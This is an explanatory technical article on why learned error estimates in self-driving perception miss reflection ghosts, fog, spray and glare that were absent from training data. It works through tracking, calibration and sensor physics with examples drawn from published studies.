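# How learned uncertainty fails when reflections or bad weather are new to a self-driving car's sensors

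## How a driving system estimates its own error

A self-driving car detects its surroundings with cameras, radar and, in many designs, LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Neural networks turn the sensor data into a list of objects with positions and sizes, and other software tracks those objects over time and plans a path around them. Every position is slightly wrong and some of the objects do not exist, so this software also needs an estimate of how much error to expect. Engineers often set the estimate by hand, but a system can also learn it from recorded drives. A learned estimate describes the errors in those recordings, but a pedestrian's reflection, a cloud of spray or a low sun can produce sensor data unlike anything in them.

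Glass can reflect a laser pulse so that a real person in front of a glass wall appears a second time behind it. An apparent object like this, produced by a signal that bounced off an extra surface, is called a ghost object. For *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) recorded 102 LiDAR frames around building entrances and glass-walled walkways. They ran PV-RCNN, a LiDAR object detector trained on the public driving dataset KITTI, on these frames. The detector reported 67.9% of the ghost reflections as pedestrians with one standard method of processing the laser returns and 75.8% with another. One of the paper's images shows a "person" box behind a glass wall where nobody stands.

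These rates come from places chosen for their glass, so they can't be used to estimate how often a car on an ordinary street encounters a ghost. The sensor also differed from the one used to record KITTI, which may have made the detector worse. Ikeda and colleagues give no confidence score or position error for the ghost person, so the illustration below uses an invented confidence score of 0.92 and an invented position error with a standard deviation of 0.15 m.

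### From laser returns to a planned path

An ordinary LiDAR unit keeps only the strongest returns of each pulse and outputs them as a cloud of 3D points. Cameras produce images, and radar measures the distance and speed of objects that reflect its radio waves. A detector takes in one or more of these data streams. In the usual design, described in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020), a base network extracts features from the raw data, a detection head turns them into candidate boxes, and a last step removes duplicates.

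The detection head produces the score of 0.92 as part of classifying each candidate. It produces a position variance only if someone has added an output for it. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *Query2Uncertainty*. For each of 900 candidates per frame, it outputs class scores, a centre, a size, a heading and a velocity, plus a variance for each centre coordinate and box dimension.

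Next comes the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, a procedure that keeps for each object a current estimate and a covariance matrix, which states how large the errors in the estimate should be and how they vary together. The filter predicts where the object will be, compares the prediction with a new detection, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the detection. For a single coordinate, the fraction it moves is

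$$K = \frac{P}{P+R},$$

where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the measurement. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, so *P* = 0.09. A detection with a standard deviation of 0.15 m (*R* = 0.0225) gives *K* = 0.8, and the estimate jumps four fifths of the way. With a standard deviation of 0.6 m, *K* falls to 0.2. A narrow error estimate therefore gives a detection a strong pull on the track, whether or not the estimate is right.

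The detection score, by contrast, helps determine whether a track exists at all. In *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026), a detection that matches no existing track starts a new one if its score passes a threshold. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues, 2020) instead requires matches in three consecutive frames. This filters out flickering errors, but a reflection in a fixed pane can easily last longer than three frames.

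Real systems merge detections from several detectors. In the open-source driving system Autoware, the *multi_object_tracker* accepts up to twelve streams of detections, including LiDAR, camera-LiDAR and radar. Each stream has one setting for whether it can start new tracks and another for whether the tracker can rely on its existence probability, the stated chance that a reported object is real. Both default to "true". The settings are stored in a configuration file and apply to the whole stream, so a LiDAR detector that is reliable on most streets keeps the same settings beside a glass façade.

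The last stage is the planner. Osterburg and colleagues point out that some planners use the track's covariance directly, so an estimate that is too large makes the car needlessly cautious and one that is too small can make it unsafe. Hammam's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving* (2026), explains that the car can slow down or keep a greater distance when the confidence score for an object's class is low. The ghost pedestrian has a score of 0.92, so the car would probably brake for a person who isn't there. It is worse if spray shifts a real pedestrian's box by a metre and the stated error stays at 0.15 m, because the planner may then leave too little room.

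### Three sources of a learned error estimate

A learned noise model is any part of the system that estimates the size or distribution of measurement error from training data. It can be a fitted sensor distribution, a variance head or a learned measurement covariance.

A fitted sensor distribution describes what a sensor and its detector will report, given what is really there. *Bounding Box Detection in Visual Tracking* (2023) fits one for camera tracking. It matches detections to hand-made annotations in each video frame and uses the matches to estimate three quantities that engineers often choose without data: the spread of the position errors, the probability of detecting an object that is present, and the expected number of false detections. Ghost objects caused by reflections count as false detections in this model, but the expected number is little help in predicting clusters of them,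 such as ten in one shop window after a kilometre without any.

Beemelmanns and colleagues' detector has an extra network output called a variance head. Its value depends on the input, so it can be small for a nearby car in full view and large for a distant car with few laser points. Training adjusts this output by comparing predicted boxes with annotated ones.

A learned measurement covariance is the *R* of the Kalman filter, estimated from data. Chiu and colleagues pair each detection in the training set with an annotated object if their centres lie less than 2 m apart, and take the variance of the differences:

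$$R_{xx} = \mathrm{Var}(D_x - G_x),$$

where *D* is the detected and *G* the annotated position. They do the same for the other coordinates, the heading and the dimensions of the box. Osterburg and colleagues refine this with a separate matrix for each class of object, turned to the object's heading. Under such a scheme a ghost pedestrian gets the same *R* as a real one facing the same way. More flexible versions exist: *3D Multi-Object Tracking with Semi-Supervised GRU-Kalman Filter* (2024) replaces the hand-set noise matrices with recurrent networks, which update the filter's error estimates at every step from the latest differences between prediction and observation.

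### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Researchers usually divide a network's uncertainty into two kinds. Data uncertainty (also called "aleatoric") covers error caused by noise in the measurements. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a distant object with only a few LiDAR reflections and a camera used at night. Model uncertainty ("epistemic") covers error caused by what the network has not learned, such as a kind of object missing from its training data. A variance head estimates data uncertainty. Engineers typically estimate model uncertainty by measuring how much several networks, or several randomised runs of one network, disagree.

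One common definition uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. Data uncertainty is the average of the networks' individual entropies, and model uncertainty is the total minus data uncertainty. If two networks both give a shape a 0.5 chance of being a pedestrian, the total is 1 bit, and all of it is data uncertainty. If one network gives a probability of 1 and the other gives 0, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is model uncertainty.

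This division depends on how data uncertainty is defined, and *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review from Bosch Car Multimedia, gives two incompatible definitions. The first is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. It does not depend on the model in use, but nobody can compute it because nobody has that predictor. The second, the entropy definition above, is the uncertainty that is irreducible according to the model in use, so the figure changes with the model. The review also finds that some researchers say more data cannot reduce data uncertainty, yet compute the version that depends on the model.

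Bad weather can involve both data and model uncertainty. The same review lists rain, fog, snow and sensor blockage among the causes of data uncertainty, and they do add noise to the measurements. But a network that was never trained on snow could not have learned how much error snow adds, and that gap is model uncertainty. The ghost pedestrian also involves both kinds, because it comes out of the measuring process and the training labels did not cover it. So labeling an error as data or model uncertainty does not determine which of the system's outputs, if any, will rise when the error occurs.

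### Calibration and coverage

An error estimate is useful if it agrees with the errors that actually occur. For scores, this agreement is called calibration. Suppose a detector reports ten pedestrians with a score of 0.8 each. If it is well calibrated, about eight of them are real. If only five are real, the scores are too high by 0.3. But ten detections are too few to judge calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated detector would get six or fewer right in about 12% of such groups. Evaluators therefore pool thousands of detections.

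They also have to deal with scores of all sizes. The detection calibration error (D-ECE), as Beemelmanns and colleagues use it, sorts detections into bins by score and compares confidence with precision in each bin:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{s}_b - \pi_b \rvert .$$

Here *n* is the number of detections, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, *s̄_b* their average score, and *π_b* their precision, the share that match a real object. For example, suppose ten detections are split evenly between two bins. In the first bin, the average score is 0.9 and three of the five detections match real objects. In the second, the average score is 0.4 and two of the five match. The error is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0.15.

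A ghost counts toward calibration error as a false positive (a reported object that does not exist), but calibration error is an average over many detections. If a system reports a thousand objects at 0.9 confidence and 900 are real, the calibration error for those detections is zero, even if all hundred mistakes are reflections on one shopping street. Calibration therefore gives no guarantee about any particular place or kind of error.

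For positions, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. A variance head that outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* states a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which implies an interval for every probability *p*. Beemelmanns and colleagues divide each error by its stated standard deviation and count how many fall within the limit for *p*:

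$$r_i = \frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad s(p) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{p}{2}\right), \qquad \hat{\pi}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\lvert r_i\rvert \le s(p)\}.$$

Here *y* is the true position and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For *p* = 0.95, the limit *s* is 1.96, so a stated standard deviation of 0.15 m gives an interval of ±0.29 m. If the real standard deviation is 0.30 m, that interval contains about 67% of the true positions. The miscalibration area is the average gap between *π̂*(*p*) and *p* over all values of *p*, and it is zero when calibration is perfect.

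The coverage sum includes only detections that match a real object, because a ghost (a detection of an object that isn't there) has no true position to compare with. A detector could therefore report many ghosts and still have perfect coverage.

Trackers underestimate their own error even on matched objects. Osterburg and colleagues tested several Kalman filters against a limit that only 5% of errors should exceed. In their best variant, 24.6% exceeded it. They had tuned that filter on the same recordings they used for the test, which should have improved the result. The recordings came from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and were not chosen for glass or bad weather.

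### Three kinds of distribution shift

Calibration error and coverage describe a detector only on the data used to compute them. Both can change under a distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those that produced the training or calibration data. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested this on a LiDAR detector whose scores they had corrected, class by class, to match observed precision. Its calibration error was 1.9% on ordinary nuScenes recordings and averaged 7.1% on copies with simulated sensor and weather damage. Without the correction, the error on the damaged copies was 22.5%. Coverage for the uncorrected variance head changed less, with the miscalibration area rising from 4.7% to 6.4%. This may be partly because coverage leaves out every false positive.

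"Shift" covers situations that call for different remedies. A known condition may be more severe than it was in training, as when the training drives include only light rain and the car meets a downpour. The network has been trained on some of rain's effects but has to extrapolate to stronger ones. Engineers can examine this case with a series of tests that range from mild to severe conditions.

A condition in the training data may also be rare there but common in use. Feng and colleagues mention the motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities and extremely rare in Western Europe. A fixed covariance handles such conditions badly. If position errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 m in clear air and 1 m in spray, and one training frame in a thousand contains spray, the pooled standard deviation is 0.153 m, almost the same as in clear air. On a wet motorway where one frame in five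 contains spray, the correct pooled figure is 0.47 m. The training set does contain the necessary examples, and engineers can collect more of them or give them more weight.

The third case is an artifact that is absent from the training data, which leaves no examples to extrapolate from or reweight. An artifact is a pattern in the sensor data that comes from the measuring process or the weather rather than from an object at the place indicated. The ghost pedestrian seems to belong here, though absence is hard to prove. According to Ikeda and colleagues, KITTI, nuScenes and the similar Waymo dataset carry no labels for ghosts. Some of the recordings could still contain unlabeled reflections, in which case a detector could have learned to ignore them. The rates that PV-RCNN produced beside the glass walls suggest that it had not learned to do so.

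## How reflections and weather corrupt sensor data

A reflection makes a copy of a real object appear in the wrong place. Fog, snow and spray scatter some of the sensor's light back to it and weaken the light returning from objects behind them. Both effects can be calculated with simple physics, which explains why a ghost pedestrian, the reflected copy of a real one, passes most plausibility checks and why fog can fill one side of a street with false points and produce none on the other.

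### Where a ghost appears

A flat mirror-like surface sends a beam away at the same angle at which the beam arrived. Let *x* be the position of a real object, *q* any point on the surface, and *n* a vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface. The mirror image of the object is

$$x' = x - 2\,[(x-q)\cdot n]\,n .$$

To find it, go from the object straight to the surface and continue for the same distance behind it. Any point *w* on the surface is equally far from *x* and *x′*. A laser pulse that travels from the sensor at *s* to the surface at *w* and on to the object therefore covers a distance of

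$$|w-s| + |x-w| = |w-s| + |x'-w| = |x'-s| .$$

The last step holds because, by the law of reflection, *w* lies on the straight line from the sensor to the image. The pulse returns by the same route. The LiDAR unit places a point at *x′*, which is this distance away in the direction the pulse left.

Suppose a car drives parallel to a glass wall 5 m to its left, and a pedestrian stands 12 m ahead of the sensor and 2 m to the left. The pedestrian's ghost appears 12 m ahead and 8 m to the left, which is 3 m behind the glass. The pulse travels 9.0 m to the glass and then 5.4 m to the pedestrian, for a total of 14.4 m, which equals the straight-line distance from the sensor to the ghost. Reflection in vertical glass doesn't change heights, so the ghost is the same size as the pedestrian and stands on the ground.

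The formula for *x′* does not contain the sensor's position, so the ghost of a standing person stays at one spot in the world while the car drives past, as a real person would. It disappears only when the line from the sensor to the ghost no longer crosses the glass. If the wall in the example has a single pane 3 m wide, the ghost remains visible over 8 m of driving. At 30 km/h that takes about a second, or nine or ten frames for a LiDAR recording ten per second, so Chiu and colleagues' rule of three consecutive matches would not filter it out. An uneven façade changes little, because a pane tilted 1° out of line turns the ghost by 2° and moves it by about 19 cm.

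A walking pedestrian has a walking ghost. If the pedestrian's velocity is *v*, the ghost's is

$$v' = v - 2\,(v\cdot n)\,n ,$$

which is the same speed with the motion towards the glass reversed. Somebody who walks along the glass has a ghost that keeps pace on the other side. Somebody who leaves the road and walks towards a shop door has a ghost that walks out of the shop towards the road, and a planner may well brake for it.

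### Why sensitive LiDAR shows more ghosts

A ghost return is weak because the pulse reflects off the glass on the way out and again on the way back. If the glass reflects a tenth of the light each time, the ghost returns a hundredth of the power that a real person at the same distance would. In clear air the received power falls with the square of the distance, so the ghost at 14.4 m is as bright as a real person at 144 m. A LiDAR that can detect people up to 100 m away doesn't record this ghost, but one with a range of 150 m does. Ikeda and colleagues write that the higher sensitivity of recent sensors extends their range but also picks up more of the weak returns from indirect paths.

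Surveyors remove ghosts by finding the real objects that match them, using stationary scanners with a 360° view. Car LiDARs, according to Ikeda and colleagues, typically cover only 80° to 120°, and the real object is often outside that view. For example, if a car at a T-junction faces a glass shop front 15 m ahead, a pedestrian 2 m behind the sensor and 3 m to the side produces a ghost 32 m ahead of the car. A forward-facing LiDAR records the ghost but not the pedestrian.

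Ikeda and colleagues therefore looked for ghosts in the raw signal. Their LiDAR recorded the full waveform rather than only the strongest returns. The waveform gives the brightness of the returning light in up to 700 steps of about a nanosecond, each corresponding to 15 cm of distance. Their Ghost-FWL dataset contains 24,412 annotated frames from four indoor and six outdoor scenes, with the sensor 3 to 20 m from the glass. To label the frames, the researchers mapped each scene with a second LiDAR and marked the glass by hand. They counted a return as a ghost if it lay behind the glass and too far from any mapped surface.

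About 50 frames from each viewpoint were also added together before labeling. Sunlight and weak background reflections produce noise at random moments, which largely averages out over 50 frames. Ghosts, like real objects, return at the same moment in every frame, so adding the frames made them clearer. A system that treats error as random noise therefore can't remove ghosts by collecting more frames.

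Ikeda and colleagues used these labels to train a network to sort returns into objects, glass, ghosts and noise. On three scenes that were not in its training data, the network identified 75.1% of the ghost returns. A version trained on four scenes instead of seven, with about half the data, identified 60.3%, so variety in the training scenes seems to matter a lot.

PV-RCNN misidentified 1.34% of the ghost reflections as pedestrians when it was given the filtered points, compared with 67.9% when it was given the three strongest returns of each pulse and 75.8% with the two strongest. The test was small, with 102 frames containing 239 annotated objects. The frames come from four places, and 71 of them come from the three that are indoors. Ikeda and colleagues do not state whether scenes from these four places were also used to train the filter. If they were, 1.34% probably understates the error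 rate in new places. The comparison also counts only false pedestrians, so it doesn't measure how often the filter deletes points from real ones.

The dataset covers mainly glass in clear weather. The network also picked out some ghosts from water and metal, but the researchers give only example images for these. The dataset is not enough to infer how ghosts look through rain or fog, when the glass may be wet and the returns even weaker.

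Ghosts can also affect the car's estimate of its own position. In a separate test along a 23.4 m path in and around an office building, a mapping program's position error averaged 0.72 m with the two strongest returns, 1.55 m with the three strongest and 0.25 m after ghost removal. An error of more than a metre in the car's position shifts every object on its map by a similar amount, including objects its detector measured correctly.

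### Radar ghosts

A surface acts as a mirror if its bumps are small compared with the wavelength. Car LiDAR typically uses light with a wavelength of about 0.9 micrometres, and car radar uses waves about 4 mm long. A plastered wall therefore scatters laser light in all directions but reflects radar like a mirror. *Seeing Around Street Corners* (Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues, 2019) reports that usable radar mirrors included house walls, parked cars, a guard rail and a concrete kerb, so even a street without any glass can produce radar ghosts.

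One pedestrian can also produce several radar ghosts. Radar sends out a wide beam and finds the direction of an object by comparing the returning wave at several antennas. The signal can therefore leave by one route and come back by another. Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar*, classify detections by the number of bounces. A first-bounce detection is the real one, for which the signal goes straight to the object and back. A second-bounce ghost involves the wall on one leg of the journey, and a third-bounce ghost involves it on both. The radar takes half the total path as the distance and the direction of the last leg as the direction. For the pedestrian in the earlier example, with a wall in place of the glass, the detections are:

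| Route of the signal | Name | Apparent distance | Apparent direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar, pedestrian, radar | First bounce (real) | 12.2 m | 9° to the left |
| Radar, wall, pedestrian, radar | Second bounce | 13.3 m | 9° to the left |
| Radar, pedestrian, wall, radar | Second bounce | 13.3 m | 34° to the left |
| Radar, wall, pedestrian, wall, radar | Third bounce | 14.4 m | 34° to the left |

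The third-bounce ghost is at the pedestrian's mirror image, where a LiDAR ghost would be. The second-bounce ghosts are at positions the mirror formula alone would not give. One of them is about a metre behind the real pedestrian, on the same line of sight.

Radar also measures speed towards or away from the sensor, from the Doppler shift of the returning wave. A ghost's Doppler speed always matches the rate at which its apparent distance changes, so comparing the two doesn't expose it. The apparent distance is half the total path, and the Doppler speed is half the rate at which that path changes. If the pedestrian walks towards the car along the wall at 1.5 m/s, the radar measures ordinary walking speeds for every detection: 1.48 m/s for the real person, 1.36 m/s for the second-bounce ghosts and 1.25 m/s for the third-bounce ghost.

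Radar processing is more likely to keep ghosts that move. To remove clutter, a radar keeps only signals that stand out from their neighbours in distance, direction or speed. Walls and parked cars all have zero speed relative to the road, so a walking person and that person's ghost both stand out easily.

Scheiner and colleagues used this regularity to detect pedestrians and cyclists hidden around a corner. They located the wall with a LiDAR and treated a radar detection as a mirror image if it lay behind the wall and the line to it crossed the wall. They could then calculate where the real person was. Their network's position error averaged 0.12 m across hidden and visible people. It scored 0.58 for hidden people and 0.85 for visible ones on a tracking measure that penalizes missed people, false detections and confused identities. The mirror images were steady enough to track, so a tracker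 without information about the wall could also follow them, in the wrong place.

In the 2020 study, Kraus and colleagues tried to separate ghosts from real road users with radar alone. They used 100 recordings of one pedestrian or cyclist near a reflecting surface and trained a network to classify every radar point. About 53% of the points it classified as ghosts were ghosts (precision), and it found about 56% of all ghost points (recall). Another network, trained only to separate road users from the background, wrongly classified 7,668 points as road users, but only 603 of them, or 7.9%, were labeled ghosts. Kraus and colleagues took this low share as evidence that modern networks can already distinguish ghosts from real objects.

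But the labels covered only third-bounce ghosts. Second-bounce ghosts counted as background, so the 7.9% left them out, although the researchers found some among the errors when they looked at individual frames. In the follow-up, *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2021, preprint 2024), Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues labeled the other ghosts by hand, in 111 recordings with about 100,000 ghost points. They then tested detectors trained without ghost labels. Ghosts of all kinds caused 36% to 59% of the false detections, depending on the detector and the classes it had to distinguish, while third-bounce ghosts caused only 3% to 7%. Missing labels therefore probably explain the low figure from 2020, although the comparison is not exact because the earlier study counted points and the later one counted objects.

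Second-bounce ghosts on the same line of sight as the real person were the most common source of false detections, accounting for 19% to 37% of them. The follow-up also showed how much the network relied on speed. Without the Doppler measurement, the score for real road users, which combines precision and recall, fell from above 90% to roughly 60%. For ghosts whose last bounce was off the wall, it fell below 5%. Both studies used locations with good reflectors and a parked recording car, so neither gives a rate for ordinary driving.

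Later work makes more use of the signal's path. *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (Kweon and Monga, 2026) estimates both the direction in which a signal left and the direction from which it returned. For the second-bounce ghosts in the table, one angle is 34° and the other is 9°, and this mismatch identifies them as ghosts. A third-bounce ghost off a single wall leaves and returns at 34°, so this test cannot identify it. The published evidence for the method consists of numerical experiments. *Ghost Points Matter* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) goes further and moves ghost points back to the vehicles that caused them. Its system detects vehicles in tunnels with an average F1 score (the combination of precision and recall) of 93.7%. The system is designed for traffic monitoring, though, and a car passes many more kinds of reflecting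 surface than a tunnel contains.

### Fog

Fog droplets absorb or deflect part of a laser pulse and scatter another part straight back to the sensor. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, describe the power that returns from a solid object at distance *d* as

$$P_{\text{object}} = P_{\text{clear}}\; e^{-2\alpha d},$$

where *P*<sub>clear</sub> is the power that would return in clear air and *α* states how quickly the fog weakens the light. The factor 2 appears because the pulse crosses the fog twice. Engineers estimate *α* from the visibility *V*, defined as the distance over which about 5% of the light survives. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses *α* = 3/*V* for the weakening and *β* = 0.046/*V* for the share of light that each metre of fog scatters back.

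In dense fog with a visibility of 50 m, *α* is 0.06 per metre. An object 30 m away then returns e<sup>−3.6</sup>, or 2.7%, of its clear-air power. Whether the LiDAR still reports the object depends on how strong the fog's own return is. A rough estimate of the two is

$$P_{\text{fog}} \propto \beta L\,\frac{e^{-2\alpha r}}{r^2}, \qquad P_{\text{object}} \propto \frac{\Gamma}{\pi}\,\frac{e^{-2\alpha d}}{d^2}.$$

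Here *r* is the distance to the fog that returns the light, *L* the depth of fog that the pulse lights up at one time, and *Γ* the share of light that the object reflects. A 20-nanosecond pulse gives *L* = 3 m. With *r* = 3 m and *Γ* = 0.5, the fog returns about 44 times as much light as an object 30 m away. A LiDAR that keeps only the strongest return would place a point roughly 3 m from the car, 27 m short of the object. If the object is 10 m away, it returns about twice as much light as the fog, and the LiDAR measures its distance correctly.

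Noise from fog is uneven. Hahner and colleagues show a real foggy road with a hill on the left and open space behind a guard rail on the right. The false points form a half circle around the car, only on the right, where no solid object is close enough to return a stronger signal than the fog. A single figure for the error in fog would be too large towards the hill and far too small towards the open space. The LiDAR in these recordings could also report the last return of each pulse, which often comes from the solid object, but these last returns still included many false points.

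The errors also depend on more than visibility. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates both coefficients from droplet sizes because the simple formula for *β* is only an approximation. Two fogs with different droplet sizes may affect a LiDAR differently even if they look equally thick to a driver. In the fog tests of *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), the measured range depended on the target's distance and reflectivity as well as the fog's density.

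Some objects vanish altogether. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) gives the greatest distance at which a return still exceeds the sensor's own noise as

$$R_{\max} = \frac{\ln(\mathrm{SNR})}{2\alpha},$$

where SNR is the ratio of the reflected power to the noise. If an object's return would be 1,000 times the noise in clear air, the 50 m fog hides the object beyond 58 m. A missing object leaves no box for a variance head to describe, so the system states no error at all.

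Fog can greatly reduce detection accuracy. Hahner and colleagues trained the detector PV-RCNN on clear-weather recordings and tested it on real fog. Its average precision for cars, a score that falls with both missed and false detections, was 77.1% in clear weather, 70.2% in light fog and 46.0% in dense fog. Adding simulated fog to the training data raised the dense-fog score only to 47.4%.

### Rain, snow and spray

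Rain weakens laser pulses the same way fog does. In its simulated training data, *TripleMixer* (2024) models rain as a loss of brightness, and snow and fog as points moved to false positions. Real weather doesn't separate these effects so neatly, but the distinction is useful because a fainter point still marks a real surface, unlike a displaced one.

Snowflakes are much larger than fog droplets, and a single flake near the lidar can return enough light to register as a point. Falling snow therefore produces scattered, isolated points that are densest close to the car. Hardly any of them recur in the next frame, because the flakes drift and fall and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between frames. A tracker that requires several matching detections can discard most of these points. Snow on the ground, however, stays in place for days, hiding lane markings and changing the shape of kerbs and parked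 cars.

Road spray is harder to deal with than falling rain because it is concentrated. Tyres throw up a cloud of water that follows the vehicle at the same speed and stays roughly the same size, even though the individual drops change from frame to frame. A detector can report the cloud as a separate object or include it in the box around the vehicle. If a 4.5 m car trails 2 m of spray and the detector treats both as one vehicle, the box grows to 6.5 m, its centre moves back by 1 m, and its rear edge lies 2 m closer to the car behind. This error is always in the same direction and lasts as long as the spray does, so averaging over frames does not reduce it. Hahner and colleagues note that exhaust smoke causes similar false returns.

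Spray also weakens the signal from anything behind it, and some of it lands on the sensors of the following car.

### Drops on a lens and glare

A water drop on a camera lens, or on the glass in front of it, acts as a small extra lens. It is too close to be in focus, so it blurs and distorts one patch of the image, which stays in place while the scene moves past. If a detector misclassifies the patch as an object, that object keeps the same direction and apparent size in every frame, like a vehicle travelling at the car's own speed. A drop or a patch of dirt on a LiDAR's cover blocks or bends the pulses that hit it, which leaves a gap or a distorted area in a fixed direction. These errors last until a wiper, the wind or a cleaning system removes the drop or dirt.

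Glare destroys information in a camera image because each pixel has a maximum value it can record. If a low sun pushes the road, the sky and a white van all to that maximum, the van has no visible edge, and no later processing can recover it from that image. A shorter exposure may keep the van visible but turn a pedestrian in the shade black. Light that bounces between the parts of the lens adds bright spots elsewhere in the image, and a wet road can cause more glare by reflecting the sun into the camera. Glare generally lasts as long as the car faces the light, which may be a fraction of a second at a tunnel exit or several minutes on a straight road in the evening.

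LiDAR supplies its own light, but sunlight contains the same near-infrared wavelengths. Sunlight therefore adds random peaks of the kind that Ikeda and colleagues averaged out. In practice, this mostly reduces range, because the noise hides faint returns from distant or dark objects.

### What weather does to radar

Sunlight does not disturb radar, and fog barely does. Fog droplets are typically a few hundredths of a millimetre across or less. That is large compared with the wavelength of laser light, but a hundred or more times smaller than the wavelength of car radar. Particles that much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little of the wave.

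Raindrops and wet snowflakes can be millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength, so heavy rain weakens radar signals and reflects some of them back. A film of water, slush or ice on the cover in front of the radar can weaken them further. Radar is more robust to weather than LiDAR or cameras, but not immune. In both of their studies, Kraus and colleagues give robustness to rain, snow and fog as a reason to use radar, but they did not measure it.

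Radar's long wavelength also makes plaster and sheet metal act as mirrors. On an ordinary street, more surfaces act as mirrors for radar than for the car's other sensors, yet the car has to rely on radar most in thick fog. The fog also weakens the cameras and LiDAR that could otherwise show a wall where radar detects a ghost object.

### The artifacts compared

Four properties determine how much trouble an artifact causes for a system that estimates its own error. Averaging reduces random scatter but not a systematic offset. A persistent artifact passes through filters that require repeated detections. An artifact that resembles a real object can receive a high confidence score. Comparing sensors gives less protection when an artifact affects several of them together. A glass front is a bad case because the law of reflection is the same for all wavelengths, so a camera, a LiDAR and a radar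 can all record the same mirrored pedestrian in the same place. The entries below for snow, spray, drops and glare are based on physics rather than measured rates.

| Artifact | Random scatter or systematic offset | Persistence across frames | Resemblance to a real object | Several sensors affected together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghost behind glass | Systematic: at the mirror image | As long as the line to the ghost crosses the glass | Very high: same size, shape and speed | Often LiDAR and camera, sometimes radar too |
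| Second-bounce radar ghost | Systematic: beyond the real object's distance | While the signal path exists, with some gaps | High: plausible speed, but few points | Usually radar alone |
| Third-bounce radar ghost | Systematic: at the mirror image | While the signal path exists, with some gaps | High: plausible speed, but few points | Radar alone at a plastered wall, several sensors at glass |
| Fog | Scattered points, but always too close | As long as the fog lasts | Low: a diffuse arc around the car | LiDAR and cameras, hardly radar |
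| Falling snow | Mostly random | Usually one frame per flake | Low, except in dense flurries | LiDAR and cameras, radar in heavy wet snow |
| Road spray | Random drops in a cloud with a systematic position | Seconds or minutes, moving with the vehicle | Medium to high | LiDAR and cameras, radar less |
| Drops or dirt on a sensor | Systematic: in a fixed direction from the car | Until something removes them | Low to medium | Separate drops on each sensor, but the same rain or spray wets them all |
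| Glare | Systematic loss of part of the image | While the car faces the light | Low, though flare can resemble a lamp | All cameras facing the light, with some loss of LiDAR range |

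## Why a learned noise model misses an artifact absent from its training data

A variance head has no labels of its own. Annotators record where each object was, but not how uncertain a detector should have been about it, so the head has to learn the variance from the errors the detector makes during training. The standard method goes back to Nix and Weigend in 1994, and Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied it to deep networks for images. For a single coordinate, training minimizes the loss

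$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 ,$$

where *y* is the annotated position, *μ* the predicted position and *σ*² the variance that the head outputs. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density at *y*. The first term punishes a large error with a small stated variance, and the second punishes a large stated variance. If the error is 0.3 m, a stated standard deviation of 0.1 m gives a loss of 2.20, 1 m gives 0.05, and 0.3 m gives the minimum of −0.70.

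To find the minimum in general, write *v* for *σ*² and *e* for the error *y* − *μ*. The derivative, which *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) also works out, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{v-e^2}{2v^2},$$

and it is zero when *v* = *e*². If the training data contain *n* examples with the same input *x*, the sum of their losses is lowest at

$$\sigma^2_{\text{best}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2 .$$

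So the best variance is the average squared error at *x* in the training data. Four examples with errors of 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 m give a variance of 0.025 m², or a standard deviation of 0.16 m. No two LiDAR frames are exactly alike, but a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so in practice it averages the squared error over similar examples.

If *n* is zero, the loss has no term that contains *σ*²(*x*), so it is the same whether the head would output a centimetre or a kilometre there. The head still outputs a number, as a network does for every input, but that number depends on weights fitted to other inputs.

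Beemelmanns and colleagues use this loss for the box centres in their detector, and most of the probabilistic detectors that Feng and colleagues reviewed use it or a close variant. The loss can fail in four ways when an artifact is new.

### The artifact resembles ordinary data

The ghost behind the glass wall in the earlier example has the size, shape and walking speed of a person 14.4 m away. If the network extracts the same features from the ghost as from a real pedestrian at that distance, the variance head must output the same variance for both. Suppose that real pedestrians at that distance had errors of 0.15 m in training. The network would then predict an error of 0.15 m for the ghost as well. More recordings of ordinary streets would make this estimate more accurate for real pedestrians but would not correct it for the ghost.

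The predicted variance describes how far a person may be from the centre of the box, assuming there is one. Even if it is accurate for the people in the training data, it doesn't measure whether the box contains a person.

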